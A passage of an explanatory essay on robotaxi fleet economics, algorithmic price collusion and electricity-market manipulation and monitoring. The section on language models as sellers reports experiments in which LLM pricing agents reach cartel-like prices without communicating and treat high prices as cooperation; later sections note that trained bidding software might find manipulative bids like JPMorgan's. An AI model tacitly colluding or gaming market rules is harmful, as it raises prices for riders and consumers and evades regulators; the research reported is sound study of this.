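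| Where the car waits | Empty miles | Next rider's wait |
|---|---|---|
| At the depot | 8 | 12 minutes |
| Parked on the street | 1 | 3 minutes |
| Circling nearby | 9 | About 3 minutes |

Parking on the street is better for the rider, the operator and traffic, but some people lose a parking space or sleep because of it. Neither the fare nor the operator's costs include that harm. A depot a mile away would remove much of the conflict, but the operator would have to pay for the land.

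In *Surges and fleets, and whether your robotaxi ride will be cheap*, Templeton argues that a larger fleet can attract more riders or charge more because its cars arrive sooner. Extra cars cost less than they seem to, since a car that drives fewer miles a year lasts longer. If this is right, operators have good reason to keep many idle cars spread around a city. These cars need somewhere to park, and free residential streets are the cheapest choice.

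### When circling costs less than parking

Seven years before the complaints, *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) examined what driverless cars would do where parking isn't free. The study is mainly about privately owned cars. After dropping off its owner, a car could park free on a street farther away, go home, or cruise, meaning drive around until the owner needs it again.

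Cruising is cheap if the car moves slowly. Using measurements from electric cars, Millard-Ball estimated that

cost per hour = $0.233 + $0.123 × speed in km/h

Driving for an hour costs nearly $3.80 at 28 km/h and $0.48 at 2 km/h, while paid parking in downtown San Francisco averaged $2.94 an hour. Driving slowly uses more energy per kilometre, but the car covers so few kilometres that the hour costs less. Slow traffic therefore reduces the cost of keeping a car on the road while it waits.

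Cars could create that traffic without communicating. If each one turns onto the slowest street at every junction, they gradually collect on the same streets and slow one another down. This is an equilibrium because a car that left for a faster street would pay more per hour. Everyone else on the road is worse off.

Millard-Ball tested this with a traffic simulator and a map of downtown San Francisco. The simulation added 7,500 cruising cars, one every two seconds. Each followed the slowest-street rule, except that it avoided dead ends and U-turns where it could, stayed out of streets where at least ten stopped cars filled more than half the space, and chose at random 1% of the time. With 4,000 cars on the streets, under 15% of the number that need parking downtown at the busiest time, speeds fell below 2 km/h. Cars that turned at random went about 5 km/h faster, so the rule caused part of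 the slowdown. The simulation contained no other traffic, so real streets would have been slower still.

Millard-Ball then took 86,453 car trips to downtown San Francisco on a typical weekday and gave each one its cheapest option.

| Cheapest option | Share of trips | Cost per hour | Extra driving per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park as before, for free | 39.4% | $0 | 0 km |
| Free street parking elsewhere | 12.7% | $0.22 | 10.3 km |
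| Return home | 7.9% | $0.20 | 5.0 km |
| Cruise | 39.9% | $0.48 | 2.7 km |

Driving from the Ferry Building to a typical free parking space and back costs $1.46, so cruising is cheaper for stays of less than about three hours.

The average cost of parking fell from $4.66 to $0.48 a trip. Using a typical estimate of how people respond to parking prices, Millard-Ball calculated that trips would rise by 98%. The extra driving per trip adds 8%, for a total increase of 106%. If the new trips also involve extra driving, the total is nearer 113%. With weaker or stronger responses to price and different cruising costs, the increase ranged from 62% to 152%.

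Total driving would more than double even if cars didn't seek out traffic jams. When Millard-Ball assumed that they cruised at the normal afternoon speed of 14 km/h, only 6% of cars chose to cruise, and most of the rest went to free street spaces. The result assumes that parking prices stay the same and that the roads have room for twice as much driving. Millard-Ball acknowledges both limits and presents the numbers as an illustration, not a prediction.

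### What robotaxis have done since

Millard-Ball expected that a fleet owner trying to cut costs would tell idle cars to cruise or look for free street spaces. Waymo's cars in Westchester took free spaces, which fits the part of the study about free parking.

There is no good evidence that robotaxis seek out slow traffic. The Atlanta loops that looked like cruising were on a quiet dead end, the kind of street the simulated cars avoided, and residents complained of speeding. Waymo also treated the loops as something to fix. California's empty miles could include some cruising, but the published totals don't separate it from rebalancing or trips to a depot.

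Robotaxi operators also have less reason to cruise than private owners do. Cruising at 2 km/h instead of paying for parking would save about $2.50 an hour, so eight hours of cruising would save as much as one $20 ride brings in. Being close to the next rider is usually worth more. Traffic jams caused by cruising would also delay the operator's own passengers. Operators would have more reason to cruise on streets their passengers rarely use, or at midday, when a fleet large enough for rush hour has many spare cars.

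Cities could use prices to weaken the incentive to cruise instead of parking. Subsidised parking on the edge of downtown would draw cars off the streets, but Millard-Ball warns that it would also make driving cheaper and encourage more trips. A ban on cruising would be hard to enforce because a cruising car looks much like one on an errand. Millard-Ball prefers two charges, one for each hour a car occupies the street, whether parked or moving, and another for distance or energy. If parking costs $4 an hour and cruising costs $0.48, charging cruising cars $3.52 an hour would make the two cost the same.

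An hourly charge would also have made Waymo pay for waiting in Westchester. But it might not have kept the cars away at 2 a.m., when even a modest expected fare might justify the cost. A city that wants quiet streets at night would probably also need to limit the number of cars or the hours they can wait.

### Do robotaxis cut drivers' pay?

In July 2026, rideshare drivers in Atlanta rallied against Waymo's expansion and circulated a petition for regulation, according to 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026). The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union said its members had reported lower pay, fewer rides and longer gaps between rides since Waymo's service began in June 2025. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the union wants to ban robotaxis from picking up passengers at the airport. Union representative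 Liza Ramsey also proposed a fee of $0.50 to $1 a ride to help drivers train for other work. She acknowledged that the union had no hard data, only widespread complaints and the screenshots of earnings that drivers share in a group chat.

Screenshots are weak evidence, because drivers who have had a bad week are more likely to post them. Pay could also have fallen for other reasons, such as more drivers competing for trips. Uber expects that overall demand may rise and says drivers outside Waymo's service area shouldn't see fewer requests. But it also lists the number of driverless cars on the road among the things that affect earnings.

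The drivers' explanation is plausible. Waymo cars and human drivers serve many of the same requests, so each Waymo ride is one fewer for drivers unless the rider would otherwise have stayed at home or travelled another way. More cars also mean fewer shortages and lower surge fees, which would benefit riders but reduce pay even for drivers who lose no rides.

The number of rides is probably large enough to notice. Waymo reported over 500,000 rides a week nationally in May, when it had nearly 4,000 cars, or about 125 per car. At that rate, 200 cars in Atlanta would provide about 25,000 rides a week. Judging whether that is a large share of the city's ride-hailing would require Uber's and Lyft's totals, which the union doesn't have.

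Uber could test the claim by comparing drivers' hourly earnings inside and outside Waymo's area, before and after June 2025. The result might understate the effect, since drivers who lost rides inside the area could move outside it and compete with drivers there.

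## Simulated fleets and pricing agents that learn against each other

Waymo had few large rivals in 2026, so nobody has yet seen two big robotaxi fleets compete for the same riders. Researchers have simulated this competition with software that learns what fares to set by trial and error. Some pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the level competition would produce without being told to collude, which economists call algorithmic collusion. Most research on collusion involves sellers with no vehicles to move, and the main simulation of competing fleets didn't test for collusion, so evidence about collusion between robotaxi fleets has to come from combining the two kinds of research.

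### Two fleets in three cities

Toft and colleagues, whose results for a single fleet appeared earlier, also split each city's cars evenly between two operators and trained both at once. They simulated the hour from 7 to 8 p.m., with 374 cars in San Francisco, 1,096 in Washington, D.C., and 650 in southern Manhattan. Each operator's software received data on its own cars, queues and latest requests, and both operators' fares from three minutes before, but no data on the rival's cars or requests. It was rewarded only for its own operator's profit.

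Simulated riders disliked long trips and high fares, but fares mattered less to people with higher wages. A $20 fare deterred someone earning twice the average as much as a $10 fare deterred someone earning the average. At the usual fare, half of the potential riders chose not to ride. Waiting times didn't affect the choice, so the fleets had little reason to compete on speed as long as they met the six-minute limit.

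The table compares one fleet with two when the software learns both fares and positions.

| City | Total profit, one fleet → two | Fare relative to usual | Riders carried | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | $12,286 → $10,415 | 0.88 → 0.66 | 1,274 → 1,379 | 1.6 → 1.9 |
| Washington | $16,816 → $13,461 | 1.02 → 0.90 | 3,860 → 4,414 | 0.6 → 1.7 |
| Southern Manhattan | $18,504 → $17,481 | 1.02 → 0.96 | 3,528 → 3,561 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

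Fares fell in every city and more people travelled. Riders also waited longer, because someone who chose one fleet couldn't use a nearby car from the other.

In Washington, the two fleets together earned $15,620 when both kept the usual fares and learned only where to put their cars, $2,159 more than when they also set fares. Toft and colleagues point out that identical fixed fares are unrealistic because they remove price competition. But the comparison shows how much two operators could gain by agreeing to stop undercutting each other.

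In the Manhattan simulations with learned fares and no rebalancing, two competing fleets earned $18,632 together, while a single fleet charged more and earned only $17,004. Toft and colleagues suggest that competitive fares may have attracted more riders. But a single owner could have charged roughly the same fares with all 650 cars, so its software probably hadn't found the most profitable fares. The single-fleet profits are therefore only a rough guide to what a monopolist could earn.

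Toft and colleagues also varied the fleet sizes in the southern Manhattan market. With 450 cars in total, the two fleets charged 1.04 times the usual fare, and with 1,250 cars they charged about 0.7 times the usual fare. A shortage of cars can therefore raise fares without collusion, though an operator also chooses how many cars to buy. When one fleet had nine-tenths of the cars, the smaller fleet charged 1.10 times the usual fare and the larger one charged 0.93 times. Tesla's and Waymo's fleets in Texas have been even more unequal in size.

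In another test, average wages ranged from $10 an hour in some districts to $30 in others. Both operators had the same reason to move cars from poorer districts to richer ones, and both did, so competition didn't protect the poorer districts. The fleets charged about 1.3 times the usual fare, carried 16% fewer people than in the standard simulation, and earned 35% more.

### What one hour leaves untested

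The standard way to measure collusion compares profits with two reference points:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what sellers earn when each sets its best price given the others' prices, and cartel profit is the most they could earn by setting prices together. An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel.

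Toft and colleagues don't calculate the competitive profit, so nobody can work out the index for their fleets. Suppose the cartel profit in Washington was the $16,816 that one fleet earned. If the competitive profit was $13,400, the two fleets' profit of $13,461 gives an index of about 0.02. If it was $10,000, the index is about 0.5. In both cases, fares are lower than with a single fleet, so lower fares don't rule out collusion. Toft and colleagues leave collusion to future work.

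The simulation also restarts after each hour. An operator can respond to a rival's fare three minutes later, but a price war that begins at 7:50 can last ten minutes at most. Real fleets compete every evening, so one could respond on Tuesday to being undercut on Monday. Software can't learn to do this if it starts each evening afresh and sees only the last round's fares.

One result counts against the idea that the fleets watch and punish each other. When Toft and colleagues hid the rival's fares in southern Manhattan, total profit was $17,689, compared with $17,481 when the fares were visible. Hiding the fares should have reduced profit if seeing them had helped the fleets keep prices up.

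### What competition should do to fares

*Competition in Electric Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems* (Turan and Alizadeh, 2020) calculates a competitive benchmark by solving for the equilibrium between two electric robotaxi companies with identical costs, rather than having them learn by trial and error. Each company sets fares between every pair of districts and decides where to send its cars and where to charge them, given local electricity prices.

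The result depends on how much riders care which company they use. Let *x* be what a ride is worth to someone and *y* how much that person likes company 1, both between $0 and $50. The most the rider would pay is

company 1: *σx* + (1 − *σ*)*y*

company 2: *σx* + (1 − *σ*)(50 − *y*)

where *σ* is between 0 and 1. If *σ* is 0.6, a rider with *x* = $40 and *y* = $30 would pay $36 for company 1 and $32 for company 2. Company 2 must charge at least $4 less to win this rider. If *σ* is 1, both rides are worth $40 and the cheaper company gets the booking.

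Turan and Alizadeh prove that two companies serving every route must charge the same fares in equilibrium. They also prove that these fares never exceed a monopolist's, as long as *σ* is at least 0.6 and rides are fairly cheap to provide. With taxi data from Manhattan, they compared two companies with one:

| *σ* | Average fare | Riders served | Each company's profit | Total benefit to riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
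| 0.6 | 20% lower | 44% more | 43% lower | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 58% lower | 73% more | 68% lower | 3 times |
| 1.0 | 89% lower | 104% more | Zero | 4.2 times |

When *σ* is 0.6, each company earns 57% of the monopolist's profit, so the two together earn 14% more than the monopolist. They earn more because the monopoly case removes the second company, which some riders preferred. A cartel that kept both brands would earn more than either arrangement, so the monopolist's profit is too low a benchmark for collusion here.

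The model also lets each company run as many cars as it wants, which makes competition fiercer than it would be during a real evening shortage. In the model, the companies compete only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later, as it could if they competed repeatedly.

### How learning programs keep prices high

Collusion is usually explained by the threat of retaliation against sellers that cut their prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) uses a market of four sellers whose product costs 1 to make. In competitive equilibrium, each charges 1.33 and earns 0.08 a round. If they all charge 2.05, each earns 0.20. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and each rival earns 0.08.

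Undercutting raises a seller's profit in a single round, but can lower it over several if the others respond by dropping to the competitive price for good. After three rounds, the seller that undercut has earned 0.34 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.50, while a seller in a market where nobody undercut has earned 0.60. Holding the high price is better for any seller that values the next round's profit at least a little more than half as much as this round's. If robotaxi fares change every few minutes, a rival could respond before an undercut had earned much.

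Calvano and colleagues (2020) started the current debate by showing that simple software can learn this kind of behaviour. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how much each price is likely to earn in each situation and updates it after every round. Each of two sellers could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last round, so each seller's table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries (described in *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025). Prices ended up above the competitive level. According to Lee's summary, the programs also punished a price cut and then returned to the high price.

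Prices can also stay high because the software never discovers that undercutting pays. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that estimate demand from their own prices and sales while ignoring everyone else's prices. In one of their examples,

sales = 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

A seller that raises its price by 1 while its rival's price stays the same loses 1 unit of sales. If the rival happens to raise its price by the same amount each time, the seller's records show a loss of only 0.6. Both sellers therefore underestimate how much their own prices affect their sales.

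| How much the rival's price moved for each 1 of the seller's own | Apparent loss of sales | Price both settle on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.56 (competitive) |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.08 (cartel) |

Two sellers can therefore reach the cartel price through a statistical mistake, without threatening each other or planning beyond the next round. Robotaxi operators could be prone to this mistake because rain or the end of a concert would raise both companies' fares at the same time.

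Wu and Zeevi also work out when the effect disappears. If every seller keeps making small random price changes, prices stop moving together and settle at the competitive level. If the random changes fade over time, prices can settle anywhere in a wide range. In simulations, prices mostly ended up above the competitive level when sellers' random changes faded at the same rate, and close to it when the rates differed. A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its estimates earns more than one that ignores them, so in this model every seller would choose to include them, and prices would be competitive.

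This result is reassuring about mistaken learning, but we can learn little from it about threats. The sellers in the model always choose the price that should earn most in the next round, so they would never give up profit now to punish a rival. More sophisticated software might do so. Grondin and colleagues find that high prices are hard to reach when Q-learning sellers have different settings, but return when the agents are slightly more complex and also learn to predict one another.

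### Learning platforms in ride-hailing

*Algorithmic collusion in a two-sided market* (Koirala and Laine, 2024) simulates two ride-hailing platforms with human drivers. The platforms set both fares and drivers' pay per mile. Drivers then choose a platform, and riders choose between the platforms and public transport. The simulated city has only two locations, with 1,500 drivers and 5,000 riders. Each platform's software gets data on how the drivers and riders are divided, but not on the other platform's prices.

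Koirala and Laine ran the same software in two simulated markets. In the first, drivers could switch platforms all at once, and competition pushed pay up toward the fares, leaving the platforms almost no profit. In the second, at most about 5% of drivers could switch in each step. Pay fell toward the cost of petrol, the lowest level the simulation allowed, and the platforms kept a large margin. Koirala and Laine call this collusion over pay.

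I think the low pay may be explained just by drivers being slow to switch platforms. Suppose a platform has half the city's drivers and raises its pay by $1 a mile. If drivers switch immediately, it could take all of its rival's drivers. If only 5% of the city's drivers can switch, it gains a tenth more drivers at first but pays the extra dollar a mile to all its drivers, old and new. Each platform then has its own reason to keep pay low, at least in the short run, whatever the other does. To distinguish this from collusion, the researchers could have raised one platform's pay by hand and watched whether the other retaliated.

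A robotaxi operator has no drivers to underpay, but the same reasoning could apply to riders who are slow to switch companies, for example because they pay one company monthly for priority. An operator that cut its fares would then earn less from its existing riders and gain few new ones.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, cover a wider range of markets. Two Q-learning platforms each set prices for two groups of users and can see the previous round's prices. The study varies the network effects (how much each user gains or loses when others join) and the outside option (how well off people are if they use neither platform).

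| Market | Collusion index after training |
|---|---|
| No network effects | About 0.3 |
| Users gain strongly from others joining, as in online games or social media | Above 0.7 |
| Riders gain from more drivers, but members of the same group compete | Slightly above 0.3 |
| Poor outside option | At least 0.55 |
| Good outside option | About 0.3 |

Ride-hailing is closest to the third row. Riders on a shared car network compete for the same cars, so having more riders doesn't in itself make the network more attractive, and this seems to limit how far prices rise. Chica and colleagues suggest that a city could reduce collusion by improving public transport or adding electric bikes. That advice is useful even if the companies aren't colluding, since good alternatives also hold down a single owner's fares.

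### Language models as sellers

A company can also set its prices with a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, which needs no training in the market. Lee describes a 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues in which two sellers using GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, even though they had no way to communicate. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

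Lee's own experiment, published in October 2026, tested what happens when sellers use different models. Each of the four sellers in the market described above was run by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash, in eleven combinations. Each combination ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. Each model was instructed to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The instructions included the cost and the allowed prices, but nothing about coordination or how demand worked. In each round, each model received the last 20 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and two short notes it had written for itself.

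| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
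| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT row shows why profit alone is a poor test. Buyers paid more than the cartel price of 2.05, even though the index is below zero, which could be mistaken for a sign of fierce competition. The sellers kept adjusting their prices toward one another's, and in most runs prices across the market rose so high that customers left. Both buyers and sellers were worse off than under competition.

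Gemini and Claude reached high prices differently, by starting above the cartel price. Gemini opened at 3.00 every time and Claude at 2.50. Their prices fell over about 30 rounds and then almost stopped falling. In four of the all-Gemini runs, however, prices stayed at 3.00, which earned each seller less than half the competitive profit. The models' notes nevertheless described this as a stable, cooperative equilibrium.

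Threats don't explain these prices very well. After round 30, Gemini sellers newly undercut by a rival lowered their own prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. A rival could therefore usually undercut them without provoking an immediate price cut, and DeepSeek did. When two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers shared a market, Gemini's prices averaged 1.85 and DeepSeek's 1.79. That six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller a profit advantage of about a quarter of the gap between competitive and cartel profit. An investigator who looked only for the most profitable seller could therefore miss Gemini, which kept the market's prices high.

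Using different models didn't reliably prevent collusion. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. The fully mixed market was clearly more competitive than the average single-model market, but the evidence for the other combinations is weaker. Lee used each company's cheapest model, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, and only one set of instructions. The ranking of the models will probably go out of date quickly, but the finding that one seller can change the whole market seems more likely to last.

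These models only set prices. They have no cars to move, no zones, and no stock that can run out. A language model running a robotaxi fleet would have to manage all three, and the experiments don't show how it would do so.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how the software learns. The table shows how long each simulation's learning would take if every round lasted three minutes, as in the fleet study.

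| Software | Rounds of learning | Time at three minutes a round |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning in two-sided markets | 500 million | About 2,900 years |
| Two robotaxi fleets | 3 million | 17 years |
| Two ride-hailing platforms | 1 million | 6 years |
| Language models | About 30 in most markets that settled | An hour and a half |

No operator could let pricing software, other than language models, learn from scratch on real riders. It would have to train in a simulator, probably against copies of itself or a guessed version of its rival. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which collusion broke down when software moved from its training environment to another market. This makes collusion less likely between operators that build their software separately, but it is less reassuring if both buy it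 from the same supplier.

Collusion also depends on how much the software explores. Bichler and colleagues describe experiments by Abada and colleagues in which Q-learning sellers that tried enough random prices didn't collude at all. But trying random prices is expensive, so a company may stop early. In a simple repeated game that Grondin and colleagues ran, software that cut its exploration quickly never settled on the best outcome, but its total reward after a million rounds was about 17% higher than that of software that explored longer and did settle on it. A company that cares about this year's profit might reasonably choose settings that cut exploration early, even if they leave prices stuck.

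**Memory and patience** help to show whether high prices come from threats or from mistakes in learning. A program can't punish an undercut it doesn't remember, so when Q-learning produced high prices with no memory, in a study by Lambin that Bichler and colleagues cite, those prices must have come from the way the software learned. Chica and colleagues' platforms had some memory, but in most tests the next round's profit counted for only 5% as much as this round's. Even then, threats can hold prices slightly above the competitive level, because undercutting a small increase gains little, but they are a poor explanation for an index above 0.7. Chica and colleagues think their platforms probably learned tacit collusion, meaning coordination without an agreement, but I suspect that incomplete learning accounts for a good part of the strongest results.

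The model of demand can also determine the outcome before any learning begins. If riders always take the cheaper car, undercutting by a cent wins the whole market, but if many of them prefer one company, a small cut attracts almost no new riders and reduces revenue from every existing ride. Turan and Alizadeh's equilibrium fares were 20% below a monopolist's in one case and 89% below in another, and the two cases differed only in *σ*. A study that assumed loyal riders could therefore find high fares without any collusion.

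The best evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations once both had adopted pricing software. Lee notes that they didn't rise when only one had. Grondin and colleagues object that the new software may have been better at pricing, which would raise margins without collusion. But Bichler and colleagues report that prices didn't change at stations with no local competitor, and better pricing should have helped those stations too. I find this fairly convincing evidence that pricing software can weaken competition outside the laboratory, though it doesn't show what the software learned. Bichler and colleagues also say there is little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices, so the petrol stations may not use the algorithm studied in most of the simulations.

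### When the sellers can also move

Robotaxi markets meet some of the conditions for collusion. There are few operators, fares change often, and anyone can request a quote from a rival's app. But collusion is harder in one respect because the cars can move. An operator could keep its fares high while sending more cars to its rival's best districts, where shorter waits would win riders. The rival would notice the missing bookings but might not know whether the extra cars or a quiet evening caused them, so it would struggle to tell when to retaliate. Toft and colleagues' simulated fleets could not win riders this way, because the simulated riders ignored waiting times.

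Operators whose assets can move could also collude by dividing a city, with each staying out of the other's half. Lee describes a similar experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two sellers using GPT models each sold two products, and each could make one of them more cheaply than the other seller could. Without communicating, each withdrew from the product that the other made more cheaply, so both faced less competition.

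Toft and colleagues' two fleets showed no obvious division of this kind in southern Manhattan, where both sent cars toward demand. But those fleets competed for only an hour at a time and had no data on each other's positions. Two real operators could see each other's cars on the street every day. If each gradually learned that some districts weren't worth competing for, riders there would have only one company to choose from, and neither operator would have to match the other's fare.

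## Electricity markets, where assets bid for themselves under a standing monitor

A city that suspected two robotaxi fleets of dividing its districts between them would struggle to prove it, because the operators hold the data on fares and car positions. In American electricity markets, companies offer the output of power plants and batteries through bidding software, and prices vary by location and change every few minutes. Regulators there have a standing body for problems of this kind, called a market monitor, which sees every seller's bids. It examines bids, prices and availability for manipulation or market power, which is a seller's ability to raise the price and profit from it.

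### What a battery's bid means

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the power market in most of the state. Sellers tell it how much power they will supply and at what price, and its software picks the cheapest combination of offers that meets demand without overloading any line. The locational price is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour (MWh) at a particular place.

Suppose wind farms outside a city offer power at $20 per megawatt-hour and gas plants inside it offer power at $60. The city needs 150 megawatts (MW), but the line into it can carry only 100. The wind farms fill the line, which engineers then call congested, and the gas plants supply the other 50 MW. The price is therefore $20 outside the city and $60 inside.

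Suppose a battery in the city buys 100 MWh at midday, when solar power has brought the local price down to $20 per MWh. It loses 15 MWh in storage, so each of the 85 MWh it can sell cost about $24. At 5 p.m. the price is $60, and the battery's software forecasts $90 at 7 p.m.

| Decision at 5 p.m. | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Sell now at $60 | $5,100 |
| Wait, and the price reaches $90 | $7,650 |
| Wait, and the price falls to $40 | $3,400 |

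If the software relies on its forecast, it should bid about $90 at 5 p.m., nearly four times what the power cost. The $90 is an opportunity cost, what the owner gives up by selling then. An owner who is withholding power could make the same bid, so the bid alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

Tesla sells a widely used bidding system for its own large batteries. According to Tesla's *Autobidder* page, the software forecasts prices, demand and generation to choose bids and decide when each battery charges or discharges. It covers more than 30 projects with over 8 gigawatt-hours of storage, and Tesla's engineers oversee its performance. Tesla also offers some owners a guaranteed minimum revenue, which gives it a direct interest in what the bids earn.

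Tesla (2026) told the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) that people set limits, such as price thresholds and how much charge the battery must keep, and that Autobidder re-optimises within them as forecasts change. In Australia, a battery can use ten prices for selling and ten for buying. Neither document explains how Autobidder allows for the effect of its own bids on the price, which an overseer looking for withholding would most want to know.

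Tesla also argued that its software can't coordinate with rivals "without explicit human input". The simulated sellers that reached high prices without instructions give reason to doubt that this is true of all software. But software that forecasts prices and bids accordingly has less chance to learn such behaviour than software that experiments with prices and watches how rivals respond. Shared software is a separate risk. The battery owner Neoen's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) warned that the whole market could suffer if enough assets relied on the same outside bidding software without proper separation between customers.

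The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) reports that software makes the vast majority of bid changes for Australian batteries and renewable plants. The AER considers a system riskier if the owner can't check or adjust a bid before it reaches the market. The bulletin isn't binding, and the AER has delayed revising the binding guideline.

### Enron's payments for relieving congestion

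When a transmission line is congested, scheduling power in the opposite direction frees capacity on it. In 2000, CAISO paid traders for doing this. Traders at the energy company Enron worked out how to collect the payment without moving any power. Enron's lawyers described the scheme, which the traders called Death Star, in a memo that December.

Enron would schedule power north through California, against the congestion, and collect the payment for relieving it. It would also schedule the same amount back to the starting point over lines outside California's system. The two schedules cancelled out, so generation, consumption and the flow on the congested line did not change. If the payment was $20 per MWh and the return path cost $8 per MWh, a 100 MW loop would earn $1,200 an hour.

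CAISO could see only the half of the loop that crossed its own grid, and that half looked helpful. Another Enron strategy, Load Shift, was more like the station flipping at Citi Bike. Traders overstated demand in one part of the state, which made the line into it look congested, then earned money by withdrawing the false demand.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, investigated the crisis. In *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), its staff concluded that tight supply, flawed market design and inconsistent rules had made the manipulation possible, and that it would have failed in a sound market. They also found that many of Enron's strategies relied on false information. A city that paid robotaxis to enter a district would likewise need a record of the cars leaving it.

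### JPMorgan's bids and the guarantee against losses

A power plant can lose money if CAISO orders it to run and the market price turns out lower than its bid. To prevent this, CAISO makes up the difference through a payment it calls bid cost recovery. A plant that bid $50 per MWh when the price was $30 receives another $20 per MWh. The calculation uses the plant's bid, which may be higher than its actual costs.

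FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) explains how a subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan exploited this guarantee. The subsidiary controlled old gas plants in Southern California that usually cost more to run than the market price of about $30 to $35 per MWh. Each plant had a minimum output, for which CAISO's rules let the owner bid up to twice the plant's estimated cost. At one plant, JPMorgan bid $8,199 for the first 91 MWh, or about $90 per MWh. It bid −$30 per MWh for anything above that, offering to pay CAISO to take the power.

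When CAISO's software chose plants a day ahead, it compared the total cost of each plant's offer. If it took another 85 MWh at −$30 per MWh, the plant appeared to offer 176 MWh for $5,649, an average of $32 per MWh. The software therefore selected an expensive plant because it looked cheap.

CAISO also runs a second market shortly before delivery, in which plants can pay to get out of the previous day's commitments. JPMorgan bid slightly above the market price there, so the software often reduced the plant to its minimum output, and most of the cheap power was never delivered. CAISO still owed JPMorgan its full bid for the expensive part, and the recovery formula let the company keep market revenue for the same energy.

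On 22 September 2010, one generating unit earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run. The recovery payment of $159,987 turned that loss into a profit of $125,382. The following month, JPMorgan's staff told executives they forecast $1.5 billion to $2 billion in profit through 2018 if the strategy kept working for all the bank's Californian plants.

CAISO asked FERC to approve a rule change in March 2011, about six months after the strategy began. Its monitor called JPMorgan in March and April to ask about the bids. JPMorgan's staff said they wanted CAISO to select the plants and wanted to respond to the later market, but they didn't mention the recovery payments. The monitor also asked for the spreadsheets JPMorgan used to judge profitability, but didn't receive the most relevant ones until October.

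FERC investigated twelve JPMorgan strategies, ten of which the company began after the investigation had started. In 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. According to CAISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013), $124 million went back to California's electricity customers.

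People designed these bids, but trained software might find similar ones if its reward included recovery payments. A case like FERC's would then be harder to make, because FERC accused JPMorgan of intentionally misleading the market software. In its bulletin, the AER holds the owner responsible for complying with the rules however a bid is made, and warns that the software's supplier may be liable too.

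### When automated demand follows the price

Electricity prices can also swing without anyone manipulating them. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) studies what happens when customers pay the wholesale price as it changes. In the simplest version of the model, the grid operator assumes that demand in the next few minutes will equal demand in the last few, and sets the price at which power plants will supply that amount. Customers' devices adjust their demand in response, and the operator uses the new demand to set the next price.

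Suppose supply and demand balance at $50, and producers offer 10 MW more for each $1 rise in price. A disturbance pushes the price to $60. The table shows what happens if customers cut demand by 5 MW or 12 MW for each $1 rise.

| Step | Price if customers respond by 5 MW | Price if customers respond by 12 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| 1 | $45.00 | $38.00 |
| 2 | $52.50 | $64.40 |
| 3 | $48.75 | $32.72 |
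| 4 | $50.63 | $70.74 |

In the right-hand column, the $10 rise cuts demand by 120 MW. Producers reduce supply by that much only when the price falls $12 below normal, so the correction is larger than the original error. Customers then respond to the low price, and the next swing is larger still. The ratio of the two responses has the same role as the gain in the example of surge pricing with a lag.

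Roozbehani and colleagues state the condition in terms of elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when its price changes by 1%:

*θ* = the largest value, at any price, of (customers' elasticity / producers' elasticity)

With customers' elasticity taken as a positive number, the paper proves that prices settle if *θ* is below 1. This condition is sufficient, so prices may still settle in a market that fails it. The model leaves out congested lines and limits on what plants can produce.

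Automatic appliances and batteries make demand more responsive and so raise *θ*. If only 40% of the customers in the right-hand column followed the real-time price, the total response would fall from 12 MW to 4.8 MW and the swings would die out. Bids would also help, because the swings arise when the operator sets the price before it knows how customers will react. Unlike a battery that only responds to the price, one that bids gives the operator advance notice of how much it will buy or sell at each price. Robotaxi fleets could make the swings worse if thousands of cars started charging whenever power became cheap.

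### How a monitor looks for market power

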